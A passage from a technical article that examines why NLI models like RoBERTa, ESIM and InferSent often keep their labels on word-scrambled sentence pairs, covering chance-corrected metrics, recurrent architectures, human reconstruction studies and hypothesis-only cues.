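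This holds for a model that guesses, one that always gives the same answer, or any mix of the two. RoBERTa-large's P-c on MNLI is 70.7%, more than twice the chance level. With about 6,000 pairs and 100 scrambles each, sampling error is at most about one percentage point. The scrambled words must therefore still contain information about the label, and the model must be using it.

For more than 10% of the MNLI and SNLI pairs, the models gave the gold label to all 100 reordered versions. For DistilBERT, the figure was more than 25%. A model guessing at random would do this for a given pair with a probability of about 2 in 10⁴⁸.

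The choice of measure also affects which model looks worse. DistilBERT has the lowest Ω-max of the three transformers on MNLI, which makes it seem the most sensitive to word order. But it also has the highest P-c, at 77.5%, so its correct answers stayed correct after scrambling more often than those of the larger, more accurate models. P-c is the more reliable measure here because Ω-max is close to its ceiling.

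The same figures give a rough accuracy for RoBERTa-large on scrambled MNLI. The pairs it first got right contribute 90.6% × 70.7%, or 64.1 points, and the flipped pairs add about three more, for a total of 67 to 68%. That is much lower than 98.7%, but still about twice what guessing would score on text that is supposed to have no correct label.

### Subtracting chance from agreement

Agreement needs a similar correction. Jacob Cohen proposed the usual one in 1960, for two people sorting the same material into categories. As *A Re-analysis of Repeatability and Reproducibility in the Ames-USDOE-FBI Study* (2022) recounts, he wanted to count only the agreement in excess of what chance would produce:

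κ = (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ)

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement, *P*ₒ, with the agreement expected by chance, *P*ₑ. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at the chance level.

Gupta and colleagues list 33.3% as the random level for MNLI but do not subtract it. When they shuffled only the hypothesis, RoBERTa-base kept its label 79.4% of the time. (By coincidence, this is also RoBERTa-large's Ω-rand, which measures something else.) The correction gives

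(79.4 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3) = 46.1 / 66.7 ≈ 69%

A model would get the same result if it kept its label on 69% of the pairs and guessed on the rest, although there is no evidence that RoBERTa works this way. The correction also widens the gaps between transformations. Overwriting half the tokens with copies of an important one left 49.7% agreement, which corrects to about 25%. Raw agreement is 1.6 times as high for shuffling as for overwriting, and corrected agreement is 2.8 times as high.

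*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) lists five agreement measures that share this correction formula, including Cohen's kappa. The sensitivity score of Pham and colleagues is one minus the corrected score. Applied to P-c, the correction gives 56% for RoBERTa-large on MNLI and 59% on OCNLI, compared with 9% on the first round of ANLI.

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis use a version for accuracy, which they call retention:

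*R* = 100 × (*s*_pert − *c*) / (*s*_clean − *c*)

Here *s*_clean and *s*_pert are the scores on intact and altered text, and *c* is chance. The earlier estimate of 67 to 68% gives RoBERTa-large a retention of about 60% on MNLI.

Retention compares two totals, which can hide changes that cancel out. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that adding distracting material to logic problems turned 14.8% of GPT-5-mini's answers from right to wrong and 14.6% from wrong to right, so its accuracy barely moved. Agreement would catch those changes, but the same paper points out that it also counts items a model gets wrong both times. It therefore helps to report separately how often the model is right both times. For RoBERTa-large on MNLI, that is the 64.1% calculated above.

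A different kind of chance matters when two observers are compared by whether each is right or wrong. If their accuracies are *m* and *p*, and their errors are unrelated, they still match on a share *mp* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *p*) of the items. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026), a study of vision models, gives the example of two observers who are each 95% accurate and so match on 90.5% of items. *Beyond accuracy* (2020) uses Cohen's formula to remove the overlap that accuracy alone produces, which makes sense for finding out whether a model and a person fail on the same items. For scrambled pairs it would remove too much, because above-chance accuracy on scrambled text is what needs explaining.

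### Reporting each label separately

Even a chance-corrected average can hide which labels a model changes when the text is scrambled. Suppose a model's original answers are split evenly among the three labels and its overall agreement is 79.4%. It might keep 79.4% of each label, or it might keep every entailment and every neutral but only 38.2% of the contradictions. Kappa is 69% in both cases, but in the second the model probably relies on word order to recognise contradictions, or defaults to another label when the text is garbled. A table of the labels before and after scrambling would distinguish these cases. It would also distinguish Model A, which keeps all of its neutral answers and none of the others, from Model B, which keeps a third of each, although both have an agreement of about 33%.

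Real models do fall back on one answer. When Pham and colleagues shuffled the words in sentences from CoLA, the grammar task, the models' accuracy fell almost to chance, although the models were not guessing. They correctly labelled most of the shuffled sentences unacceptable, but accuracy was measured against the original sentences' labels, half of which were "unacceptable".

Talman and Chatzikyriakidis repeated an older experiment in which a RoBERTa trained on RTE pairs without nouns had scored 47.3% on intact pairs, slightly worse than guessing. That score is the exact share of one label in the test set (131 of 277), so the model had probably given that label every time. In the repeat, three training runs averaged 62.9%. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis say the 131 pairs are the entailments, but Pham and colleagues count 131 "not entailment" pairs in the same set, so it isn't clear which label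 the old model gave. An LLM showed a similar pattern, giving the same answer to 99% of RTE pairs with the nouns removed, up from 64% on intact text.

When one label is already much more common in the original answers, a fallback also raises *P*ₑ, the agreement expected by chance. *P*ₑ is calculated by multiplying each label's share before the change by its share after, then adding the products. If that LLM's most common answer was the same both times, *P*ₑ is 0.64 × 0.99 + 0.36 × 0.01, or about 64%, compared with 50% if the two labels were equally common.

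The same problem makes P-c hard to interpret on the later rounds of ANLI, where RoBERTa-large labelled only about 27% of the intact pairs correctly. Suppose 60% of those correct answers were neutral, 20% were entailment and 20% were contradiction, and the model gave scrambled pairs the same mix of labels regardless of their content. P-c would then be 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 44%, not far from the observed 46.5% and 48.0%.

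## Do recurrent networks, which read in order, do better?

Recurrent networks do not clearly do better. Two 2021 studies tested older networks alongside transformers on scrambled MNLI pairs, and their rankings conflict. Gupta and colleagues found that two recurrent models kept their labels slightly less often than BERT-type models, but Sinha and colleagues found that older networks kept their correct labels more often than RoBERTa-large did.

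There was good reason to expect recurrent networks to be more sensitive to word order. If fine-tuning made an encoder such as BERT stop using its position vectors, the encoder would give the same output for every order of the words in a sentence. An LSTM has no separate position signal that it could stop using, and a different order normally leads to a different final state. A tendency like this, which a network has before training, is called an inductive bias.

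Training can easily override this one, though. Suppose a recurrent network starts with a state of zero and simply adds the vector of each new word:

*h*ₜ = *h*ₜ₋₁ + *e*(*w*ₜ)

After the last word, the state is *e*(*w*₁) + … + *e*(*w*ₙ), which is the bag-of-words sum. An LSTM's update is more complicated, but training can push it towards something similar if the labels rarely depend on word order. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) argues that InferSent, one of the networks Sinha and colleagues tested, has no built-in knowledge of language beyond the bias that comes with recurrence, and that whether it learns the right sentence structure depends largely on the training data.

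### Aligning words without using their order

A model that ignored word order had already done well on SNLI. Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) argued in *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* that matching up words is often sufficient. In their example, the premise is that Bob cannot sleep because of thunder and lightning outside. "Bob is awake" follows because "awake" matches "cannot sleep". "It is sunny outside" is a contradiction because "sunny" conflicts with "thunder and lightning".

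Their model begins with soft alignment, which finds the words in one sentence that are most relevant to each word in the other. Let *a*ᵢ be the vector of a premise word and *b*ⱼ the vector of a hypothesis word. A small network *F* transforms each vector, and the model scores every pair of words:

*e*ᵢⱼ = *F*(*a*ᵢ) · *F*(*b*ⱼ)

It then converts the scores for each premise word into weights that add up to 1, and uses them to blend the hypothesis words:

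βᵢ = Σⱼ *w*ᵢⱼ *b*ⱼ, where *w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*e*ᵢⱼ) / Σₖ exp(*e*ᵢₖ)

Suppose the hypothesis is "Bob is awake" and the premise word "sleep" has scores of 0, 0 and 3 with its three words. The exponentials are 1, 1 and about 20.1, so the weights are 4.5%, 4.5% and 91%. The blend for "sleep" is therefore mostly "awake". The model also blends premise words for each hypothesis word.

Next, another small network compares each word with its blend and outputs a vector. The model sums these vectors for each sentence, and a classifier predicts the label from the two sums.

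This model would keep its label for every scrambled pair. The score for two words, such as "sleep" and "awake", depends only on those words, so shuffling either sentence leaves the weights the same and only changes the order of the terms in the sums.

Even so, the decomposable attention model scored 86.3% on SNLI, with about 382,000 weights besides the word vectors. One LSTM with about 3 million weights, which encoded each sentence separately, scored 80.6%. An optional extra step that gave the decomposable attention model some information about the distance between words raised its score only to 86.8%.

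Parikh and colleagues also list pairs whose label depends on word order. In one, the premise is "The horses pull the carriage, holding people and a dog, through the rain" and the hypothesis is "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog." Their model labeled this pair entailment, while two systems with access to word order correctly labeled it contradiction. Another contradiction pairs "A band playing with fans watching" with "A band watches the fans play." All three systems labeled it entailment, so access to word order did not guarantee that a system would use it where the label depended on it.

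### How ESIM and InferSent use order

ESIM, the Enhanced Sequential Inference Model, adds LSTMs to this kind of alignment. Chen, Ling and colleagues (2016), in *Enhanced LSTM for Natural Language Inference*, introduced it, and *pair2vec* (2018) describes it as the former best model on both SNLI and MNLI. It works in five steps:

1. A bidirectional LSTM, or BiLSTM, reads each sentence from both ends. Joining the two states at each word gives a vector for that word in its context.
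2. Soft alignment compares every premise vector with every hypothesis vector and forms the blends, as above.
3. For each word, the model joins its vector, its blend, the difference between them and their product, number by number.
4. A second BiLSTM reads these comparisons in sentence order.
5. Pooling takes the average and the maximum of each number over all the positions, and a classifier chooses the label.

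Only the two BiLSTMs use word order directly. The alignment step gives no preference to words in similar positions, so "awake" can match "sleep" wherever it appears, as long as its vector still mainly reflects the word itself. When Chen and colleagues replaced the first BiLSTM with a network that processed each word separately, accuracy on SNLI fell only from 88.0% to 86.3%. Replacing the second instead lowered it to 87.3%. ESIM could therefore still label most SNLI pairs correctly after losing much of its ability to process words in order.

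*Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017) introduces InferSent, which reads each sentence separately with a BiLSTM and doesn't align words between them. The BiLSTM produces a list of 4,096 numbers at every word. For each place in the list, InferSent keeps only the largest value found anywhere in the sentence. This gives one vector for the premise, *u*, and one for the hypothesis, *v*. The classifier receives *u*, *v*, the absolute difference |*u* − *v*| and the product *u* ∗ *v*, the last two computed number by number.

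Taking the maximum lets InferSent match words regardless of position. Suppose one of the numbers becomes large whenever the LSTM reads a word for an animal. If the premise contains "dogs" and the hypothesis contains "animals", the maximum of that number will be large in both *u* and *v*, wherever the words appear. The classifier can use that as evidence for entailment.

Conneau and colleagues compared seven encoders on SNLI, and a BiLSTM that takes the maximum over its states scored highest, at 84.5%. A similar two-way recurrent network that used only its final states scored 80.9%. Discarding positions did not always help, since averaging the BiLSTM's states also discards them and gave the lowest score, 78.2%.

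Pooling can preserve some information about word order, because the states being pooled can reflect context. *What Simple Readouts Miss in Continuous Language Diffusion* (2026) measured this in transformers by comparing the averaged vectors of original and shuffled text, where a similarity of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. For context-dependent vectors from T5, a Google language model, the similarity was 0.91 after shuffling in blocks of eight words and 0.73 after shuffling single words. For T5's basic word vectors, which ignore context, it stayed near 0.90 throughout. If an LSTM's states reflect word order, some of that information can likewise survive pooling.

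### Agreement on MNLI

Gupta and colleagues tested two versions of ESIM. One used GloVe, which gives each word a single fixed vector. The other used ELMo, a pretrained recurrent language model whose vector for a word depends on the rest of the sentence. They also tested XLNet. As in their other experiments, they altered only the hypothesis.

The table shows average agreement in percent. The last column covers all nine changes, including one in which a crude translation system generated a new hypothesis from the premise.

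| Model | Word-order changes | Gradient-based changes | All nine changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESIM with GloVe | 74.2 | 75.3 | 73.5 |
| ESIM with ELMo | 76.5 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| XLNet | 81.3 | 62.1 | 70.1 |
| BERT-base | 80.5 | 57.0 | 67.1 |
| RoBERTa-base | 82.4 | 65.6 | 71.7 |

Every BERT-type model averaged between about 79% and 83% agreement on the word-order changes, so both ESIM models were somewhat more sensitive to order. The ESIM models look worse than most of the others in the last column only because their labels stayed the same more often after the gradient-based changes, which delete or replace words. Results on those changes are weak evidence about whether reading in order helps.

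XLNet is a transformer, not a recurrent network. Gupta and colleagues grouped it with ESIM because its pretraining was auto-regressive, meaning that it learned to predict tokens one at a time from those already available. They regarded this as a bias towards word order. However, XLNet predicts tokens in many different orders, using information about their positions, so its training doesn't resemble an LSTM's left-to-right reading. Its results are also close to those of BERT and RoBERTa. The study's evidence about recurrence therefore comes from the two ESIM models.

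Recurrent networks have a small advantage in the word-order average, but it may come from CopySort rather than from Sort, Reverse and Shuffle. CopySort uses the alphabetically sorted premise as the hypothesis. For this change, Gupta and colleagues counted every entailment answer as agreement, whatever the model's original label. They don't report ESIM's CopySort result separately. If ESIM with GloVe answered entailment for about 69% of these pairs, compared with BERT-base's 81%, the two models would have the same average over Sort, Reverse and Shuffle. And if BERT-base's word-order average is calculated from its separate results instead of taken as published, ESIM with ELMo is only one point lower than BERT-base.

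### Correct answers that survive scrambling

Sinha and colleagues trained two BiLSTMs, one of them InferSent, and a convolutional network on MNLI. A convolutional network combines each word with its neighbours, layer by layer, instead of carrying a state through the sentence. As with the transformers, they scrambled both sentences in each pair 100 times and recorded how often each model gave the gold label.

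In this table, P-c covers only pairs that the model labelled correctly before scrambling. Ω-rand is the share of all pairs for which more than a third of the scrambles received the gold label. The last column gives an estimate of accuracy on a single scrambled pair, calculated in the same way as the earlier estimate of 67 to 68% for RoBERTa-large. The estimate assumes that the published accuracy and the other measures cover the same pairs.

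| Model | Accuracy, intact | P-c | Ω-rand | Estimated accuracy, scrambled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 65.8 | 84.2 | 71.2 | 64–68 |
| BiLSTM | 66.2 | 80.0 | 71.1 | 62–65 |
| Convolutional network | 63.1 | 77.3 | 68.4 | 59–61 |
| DistilBERT | 80.0 | 77.5 | 77.9 | 68–69 |
| RoBERTa-large | 90.6 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 67–68 |

Measured by P-c, InferSent was the least sensitive to word order and RoBERTa-large the most sensitive. The accuracy estimates are consistent with this. RoBERTa-large was about 25 points more accurate than InferSent on intact pairs, but at most about four points more accurate on scrambled ones, so most of its advantage depended on word order.

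InferSent, by contrast, kept at least 95% of its above-chance accuracy. Its 65.8% on intact pairs is also close to the 64.8% that Williams and colleagues reported for a bag of words on MNLI. These accuracies suggest that InferSent gained little from reading in order. Order still had some effect, since about 16% of the scrambles of pairs it had labelled correctly received a different label.

Sinha and colleagues also looked at which scrambles the models accepted. For each word, they recorded which parts of speech usually appeared nearby in the training data, such as a noun near "the", and measured how closely each scramble matched these patterns. The transformers accepted more scrambles when the match was better. For InferSent, the BiLSTM and the convolutional network, acceptance stayed level or fell. These results give no sign that the recurrent networks relied more on local word order than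 the transformers did, though the correlation doesn't show what caused the answers.

The older networks were less confident than the transformers when they gave a scrambled pair the gold label. Lower confidence is more appropriate for meaningless text, but these networks were also much less accurate on intact text, so it may reflect a weaker model rather than any ability to recognise nonsense. Sinha and colleagues say that being a worse model has some benefit here.

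### Why the studies rank the models differently

The most likely reason is that P-c uses a different set of pairs for each model. The pairs that InferSent labelled correctly were probably easier, on average, than those that RoBERTa-large labelled correctly, and many of InferSent's pairs may have been solvable from the words alone. RoBERTa-large also solved harder pairs, which it could get wrong when the word order changed.

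This could account for the entire gap in P-c. Suppose RoBERTa-large correctly labelled every pair that InferSent did, and gave the gold label to 84.2% of their scrambles, as InferSent did. These pairs make up 65.8% of the dataset, so they would contribute 55.4 points to RoBERTa-large's overall figure of 64.1 (90.6% × 70.7%). The remaining 8.7 points would come from the other 24.8% of pairs that it labelled correctly, so it would have given the gold label to 35% of their scrambles (8.7 / 24.8), about the chance level. The two models could therefore be equally insensitive to order on the easy pairs. Comparing them only on pairs that both labelled correctly would test this.

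In Sinha and colleagues' experiment, the ranking reverses under Ω-rand, which includes pairs whether or not the model got them right before scrambling. RoBERTa-large scores 79.4% and InferSent 71.2% on the same kind of scramble. A more accurate model has more gold labels to preserve, so this reversal doesn't make Ω-rand the better measure of sensitivity to order.

Gupta and colleagues' agreement measure has a different problem. It includes predictions that were wrong before the sentences were scrambled, and these probably change more easily. A less accurate model makes more of them, so its agreement could be lower even if it made little use of word order. This may explain part of ESIM's lower agreement, since ESIM scored 88.0% on SNLI and RoBERTa-base scored 90.9%.

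Only Sinha and colleagues scrambled the premise, which may also matter, but it isn't clear whether an intact premise helps ESIM more or less than it helps transformers. The two studies also tested different recurrent models. ESIM aligns words across the sentences, while InferSent encodes each sentence as a vector and then compares the two, so a difference between them may not be due to recurrence.

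Even the ranking by P-c changes between datasets. On the Chinese dataset OCNLI, P-c was 80.8% for the convolutional network, 77.1% for InferSent, 72.6% for RoBERTa-large and 70.1% for the BiLSTM. The BiLSTM was less sensitive to word order than RoBERTa-large on MNLI but slightly more sensitive on OCNLI. Neither study gives good evidence that reading words in order makes an NLI model depend on their order.

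### A newer model with recurrent layers

Some LLMs use recurrence again, usually combined with attention. One of them, Qwen3.8-27B, is among the models that Talman and Chatzikyriakidis tested in November 2026. Alibaba's Qwen team lists 64 main layers, 48 of them Gated DeltaNet layers and 16 full attention layers. *Qwen3.8 27B*, a page about a compressed version of the model, describes the DeltaNet layers as having a fixed-size recurrent state. Like an LSTM, these layers carry information forward in that state.

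When the words of both sentences were shuffled, Qwen3.8-27B, whose layers are mostly recurrent, was in the middle of the group on both MNLI and ANLI. On MNLI, it kept 46% of its above-chance performance, as did GPT-4o, while both sizes of OLMo 3 kept 52%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro kept 42% and Muse Glimmer kept 32%. On ANLI, Qwen3.8-27B kept 15%, and the others kept between 2% and 26%.

This is only weak evidence about recurrence, because the models also differ in size and training data, and Qwen3.8-27B's attention layers can still compare distant words directly. A better test would be to train a recurrent network and a transformer of similar size on the same text, then scramble sentence pairs that both label correctly.

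## Is the meaning really destroyed, and can people still answer?

A scrambled sentence has no correct label only if its meaning is gone. Gupta and colleagues asked crowd workers whether sentences were comprehensible, and the workers rejected about 95% of the reordered ones. But a reader can call a string incomprehensible and still work out roughly what it was about. Given "rock the throws Sam", most people could say who throws what. If many scrambled sentences are like this, a model that gives the same answer after scrambling may not be making a mistake.

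### What crowd workers made of altered text

To test comprehensibility, Gupta and colleagues took 100 sentences from each of their nine transformations and an equal number of intact sentences. Three workers judged each sentence, and the majority decided. The workers found 94% of the sorted and shuffled sentences incomprehensible and 96% of the reversed ones, compared with 8% of the intact ones.

Drop deletes half the tokens, and they rejected 86% of the resulting sentences, slightly fewer than after Shuffle. RoBERTa-base, by contrast, changed its label more often after Drop than after Shuffle. Part of that difference may be reasonable, because a shortened sentence can be readable and mean something new.

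In a second test, closer to the models' task, Gupta and colleagues gave workers 450 altered NLI pairs, 50 for each transformation, and asked them to reconstruct the text as well as they could before choosing a label. The workers chose the correct label for 77% of intact pairs and 35% of altered ones, compared with about 33% for guessing.

But the 35% is an average over all nine transformations, and only Sort, Reverse and Shuffle simply reorder the original hypothesis. Three others build a new hypothesis from the premise, for example by copying a single word. If the correct label was the one for the original pair, nobody could have worked it out from those three. We don't know how well workers did on the reordered hypotheses, because they would also have averaged 35% if they had scored 45% on the three reorderings and 30% on the other six transformations.

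We can still compare the workers with RoBERTa-base on the six transformations that alter the original hypothesis. The workers labelled about 158 of the 450 pairs correctly. Even if all 158 were among the 300 pairs from these six transformations, they would have scored only 53% there. RoBERTa-base was right on 87.3% of intact MNLI pairs and changed its label for 30.4% of pairs on average across the six, so it was still right on at least 56.9%. The model therefore did better than the workers, although it was already about ten points more accurate on intact pairs.

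### Two experts and a selected sample

Sinha and colleagues ran a smaller test in which two NLI experts, one of them a linguist, each labelled 200 MNLI pairs with both sentences scrambled. One scored 58.1%, which is clearly better than chance, and the other scored 37.8%, which may not be. Both scores had margins of error of just under seven points.

RoBERTa-large scored 100% on the same scrambled pairs, but only because Sinha and colleagues chose scrambles that it had already given the gold label. Half of the scrambles came from pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly in their original order and half from pairs it had got wrong, though the second group is only 9.4% of the dataset.

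The table uses the published figures to make a fairer comparison. RoBERTa's scores are averages over all scrambles of each pair, including those the model got wrong. The last column weights the two groups by their shares of MNLI, 90.6% and 9.4%.

| | Pairs RoBERTa first got right | Pairs RoBERTa first got wrong | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert | 64.9 | 51.5 | 64 |
| Second expert | 41.1 | 34.9 | 41 |
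| RoBERTa-large | 70.7 | 33–38 | 67–68 |

The first expert scored about four points below RoBERTa, well within the margin of error of roughly nine points, and the second scored about 27 points below. So the common summary that models can do this task and people can't is too simple, at least for one of the two experts.

The comparison may still overstate how well the experts can label scrambled sentences. The scrambles that RoBERTa labelled correctly may have kept the most useful clues, which would make them easier for people too. The first expert also seems to have done badly on at least one label, since their macro F1 was only 45.4%. This score is an average over the three labels, and it falls when a label is missed or overused.

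This is very little evidence about people. In 2026, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis had 14 volunteers label new sentence pairs, but only in their original order, so the results don't show whether people can label scrambled ones.

### When word order repeats what the words already tell

A person or a model might succeed partly because word order is often redundant. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024), in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?*, propose this as an explanation for the models' behaviour. In "Sam throws the rock", Sam must be the thrower, because rocks can't throw people. In "Sam beats John", either man could be the winner, and only the word order shows which. Grammar can help too. In "The cat is chasing two balls", the singular "is" goes with "cat", not "balls".

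In *Experimentally measuring the redundancy of grammatical cues in transitive clauses*, Mahowald, Diachek and colleagues (2022) measured how often people can tell which noun is doing the action without relying on word order. They took verbs with their subjects and objects from real text and removed the grammatical markings. Participants saw the verb followed by the two nouns in random order, as in "chewed bone dog", and picked the one doing the action.

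Across four experiments, 309 English speakers answered correctly about 89% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Russian speakers scored 87%. Russian relies more on word endings than on word order to show who does what, and the participants had neither cue.

People did best on clauses in which a living thing acted on a lifeless one, as in "guys cooked food", and worst when it was the other way round, as in "shops have owners". Clauses with two living things were also difficult, since "Petrarch meets Laura" is as plausible as "Laura meets Petrarch".

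These experiments left out clauses with pronouns, which made up about 85% of the transitive clauses in the English sample. Many pronouns show their role by their form, such as "I" and "me". In a sample of 169 clauses with pronouns, 66% contained a form like this. If people can always use it, and score 88% on everything else, the overall rate is

0.15 × 0.88 + 0.85 × (0.66 × 1 + 0.34 × 0.88) ≈ 94.7%

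Mahowald and colleagues conclude that at most 10 to 15% of clauses require grammatical cues for people to tell who did what. They suggest this could explain why models do well on scrambled text. A model could fail on every sentence that depends on word order, and its average score would hardly drop.

The participants' task was much easier than judging a scrambled NLI pair, however, because they knew which word was the verb and which two nouns belonged to it. A shuffled sentence may have several verbs and nouns, along with adjectives and negations that could attach to any of them. After shuffling "The tired guard thanked the new teacher", a reader can't tell who was tired, who was new or who thanked whom.

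Small uncertainties also add up. If a sentence contained three relationships and a reader guessed each one correctly 89% of the time, independently of the others, the reader would get all three right only 70% of the time, and all six in two such sentences about 50% of the time. Mahowald and colleagues warn that their estimate covers only subjects, verbs and objects, and that whole sentences would be harder. But an NLI label may depend on only one of these relationships, or on none.

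### Measuring redundancy with a reordering model

To test their explanation on RoBERTa, Chen and colleagues needed a number for each sentence. They used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more probable one thing becomes once we know another. For a sentence *s* and a scrambled version *t*, it is

PMI(*s*; *t*) = log₂ [*p*(*s* | *t*) / *p*(*s*)]

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of the sentence among all possible sentences, and *p*(*s* | *t*) is its probability given the scrambled words. If the words raise that probability from one in a million to one in two, the ratio is 500,000 and the PMI is about 19 bits. Chen and colleagues expected models to keep their answers more often when PMI was high.

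Because *p*(*s* | *t*) is unknown, they trained a model to estimate it. They scrambled each of 100,000 sentences from English Wikipedia six times and trained the language model T5 to restore the original order. They used the probability that this reordering model assigns to the original sentence as their estimate of *p*(*s* | *t*), and they estimated *p*(*s*) with an ordinary T5. If *p*(*s*) is accurate, a poor reordering model can only make the average PMI too low, so better training brings the estimate closer to the true value.

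Chen and colleagues tested the reordering model on two sets of 1,000 artificial sentences. It restored 94.8% of sentences like "Sam throws the rock", where other cues show who or what does the action, but only 50.6% of sentences like "Sam beats John", about what we'd expect if it ordered the two names at random.

With real sentences, the model sometimes produced a different question or claim from the same words. For example, it turned a question about how India would be affected if Donald Trump became president of the US into one about how the US would be affected if he became president of India. Other errors were harmless, such as turning "Germany is the powerhouse of the EU" into "the powerhouse of the EU is Germany".

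They then used a regression to test whether PMI predicted RoBERTa's consistency, their term for keeping the same label. The regression covered seven tasks with two possible answers each, included only examples that RoBERTa had originally answered correctly, and accounted for sentence length. The estimated effect of PMI was 1.87, with an interval from −0.09 to 3.67.

An estimate of 1.87 means that each one-unit increase in PMI, on the scale used in the regression, multiplies the odds of a consistent answer by about 6.5. The interval ranges from a slight decrease in the odds to a 39-fold increase. Chen and colleagues call the effect significant, but the interval includes zero, so I'd treat it as suggestive.

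The effect also varied by task. RoBERTa's consistency was high at almost any PMI on SST-2, which asks whether a film review is positive or negative, but near chance on RTE when PMI was low. RTE was the only standard NLI dataset of the seven, so the study did not test redundancy on MNLI or SNLI, where models keep so many of their answers after scrambling.

### A problem with the measure

PMI has a more basic weakness as a measure of redundancy. With random shuffling, every order of the same words is equally likely to produce a given scramble. The probability of the original sentence given the scramble is therefore its share of the total probability of all sentences made from those words:

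*p*(*s* | *t*) = *p*(*s*) / *P*(words)

Putting this into the definition of PMI gives

PMI(*s*; *t*) = log₂ [1 / *P*(words)]

If the probabilities were exact, PMI would depend only on how unusual the collection of words is, not on their order.

Suppose the words in "Sam beats John" have a total probability of one in a thousand, split equally between the two possible winners. Suppose the words in "Sam throws the rock" have the same total probability, but only one sensible order. Seeing the words multiplies the probability of the correct sentence by 1,000 in both cases, so the PMI is about 10 bits for both, even though readers need word order only for the first sentence. A more direct measure would be −log₂ *p*(*s* | *t*), the information still missing once the words are known, which is one bit for the first sentence and zero for the second.

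In practice, the estimates may still partly reflect redundancy, because the probabilities come from two imperfect models. Chen and colleagues found negative PMI for many sentences, which would be impossible with exact probabilities, since *P*(words) can't be greater than 1. They interpret these values as a sign that the model preferred another order. But a low PMI could also mean that the words are common or that the reordering model made a mistake. Their regression therefore supports the redundancy account less strongly than the contrast between the two sets of artificial sentences does.

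### Rebuilding whole sentences

Psychologists have also asked people to restore longer sentences. In *Composition is the Core Driver of the Language-selective Network*, Mollica, Siegelman and colleagues (2020) took 12-word English sentences and repeatedly swapped neighbouring words. After seven swaps, one sentence read "their last on they overwhelmed were day farewell by messages and gifts". Most readers can probably still work out that farewell messages and gifts overwhelmed someone on their last day.

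A harsher version moved words that belong together as far apart as possible. It turned "larger firms and international companies tended to offer the biggest pay rises" into "larger international tended biggest rises and the to firms companies offer pay".

A group of 180 people tried to rebuild the scrambled sentences with no time limit. The published regression implies that a typical participant restored a typical sentence about 85% of the time after one swap and 53% after seven, but only 21% in the harsher version. The true rates were probably lower, because the researchers excluded answers with the wrong number of words, which removed 6% of the trials with one swap and 34% of those in the harsher version.

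The shuffles in the NLI experiments probably fall between the last two conditions. Seven local swaps moved only about four words per sentence, while Sinha and colleagues moved every word and Gupta and colleagues separated every pair of neighbours. Neither group deliberately pushed related words as far apart as possible.

Mollica and colleagues also scanned people's brains as they read. The regions that respond to language reacted as strongly to sentences with seven local swaps as to intact ones. With the harsher scrambling, the response fell to the level produced by a list of unconnected words. They concluded that the brain combines nearby words that make sense together, even if the order is ungrammatical.

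Kauf, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic inputs must be syntactically parsable to fully engage the language network*, proposed another explanation, that people mentally repair the word order first. They tested this with sentences presented backwards, which keep related words close together but are hard to repair. Participants saw one new word at a time and could drag the words into a better order after each one. They repaired local swaps well, but their versions of the backward and harshly scrambled sentences were much less grammatical. In a brain scanner, backward sentences produced only about 67% of the response to normal sentences, while grammatical nonsense produced about 97%.

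Gupta and colleagues' NLI experiments included the same transformation, which they called Reverse. RoBERTa-base usually kept its label after Reverse, even though people struggle to rebuild such sentences as they read. A person who noticed the reversal could start from the last word, and neither brain study asked people to judge entailment. Still, the difficulty people had with backward text shows that keeping related words together isn't enough for normal reading.

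### How far redundancy excuses the models

Redundancy probably explains some of the correct answers. The first expert's score suggests that a determined reader can recover the label of many scrambled MNLI pairs, so the claim that no label is ever correct for them is too strict. If a scrambled hypothesis can only mean that there are boats near some bars, entailment is a sensible answer for a model to give.

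Reconstructing the sentences is a weaker explanation for why RoBERTa did so much better than the crowd workers and the second expert, who were given the same kind of text. RoBERTa might be better than most people at putting sentences back together, but it could also reach a similar score without doing so. The bag-of-words model that Williams and colleagues tested on MNLI doesn't use word order, and it scored only a few points below RoBERTa-large's estimated accuracy on scrambled pairs.

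Redundancy also doesn't justify the models' confidence. A careful reader given the words of "Sam beats John" in scrambled order would be sure that somebody won but not who. Yet RoBERTa-base was almost as confident, on average, about reordered MNLI hypotheses as about intact ones. If the model were reconstructing the sentences, it should have been much less confident whenever the words allowed readings that led to different labels.

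## Can the label be predicted from the words alone?

For many pairs, the label can be predicted from the words alone. Scrambling keeps every word, so any clue that depends only on the words survives. NLI datasets contain two main kinds of such clues. A hypothesis-only cue is a word or pattern in the hypothesis that tends to go with one label, whatever the premise is. Lexical overlap is how much the hypothesis reuses the premise's words, and high overlap tends to go with entailment.

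### Clues in the hypothesis

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a text classifier on hypotheses without their premises. Nobody can judge whether a hypothesis follows from an unseen premise, so the classifier should have done no better than always giving the most common label, which scores 34.3% on SNLI and 35.4% on MNLI, but it scored 67.0% and 53.9%. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test with a version of the recurrent network InferSent and got 69.0% on SNLI and 55.5% on MNLI.

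These clues come from the way crowd workers write. In one SNLI premise, a woman selling bamboo sticks talks to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis is vaguer, saying that at least three people are on the dock. The neutral hypothesis adds a purpose, that she is selling the sticks to help provide for her family. The contradiction uses "not", saying that she is not taking money for any of them. These habits show up in the word counts across half a million pairs. Entailed hypotheses often contain general words such as "animal" and "outdoors". Neutral ones tend to have modifiers such as "tall" and "sad", or a reason that starts with "because". "Nobody", "no" and "never" are signs of contradiction, and so is "sleeping", which rules out almost anything else a person in a photo might be doing. "Cat" is also a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos show dogs.

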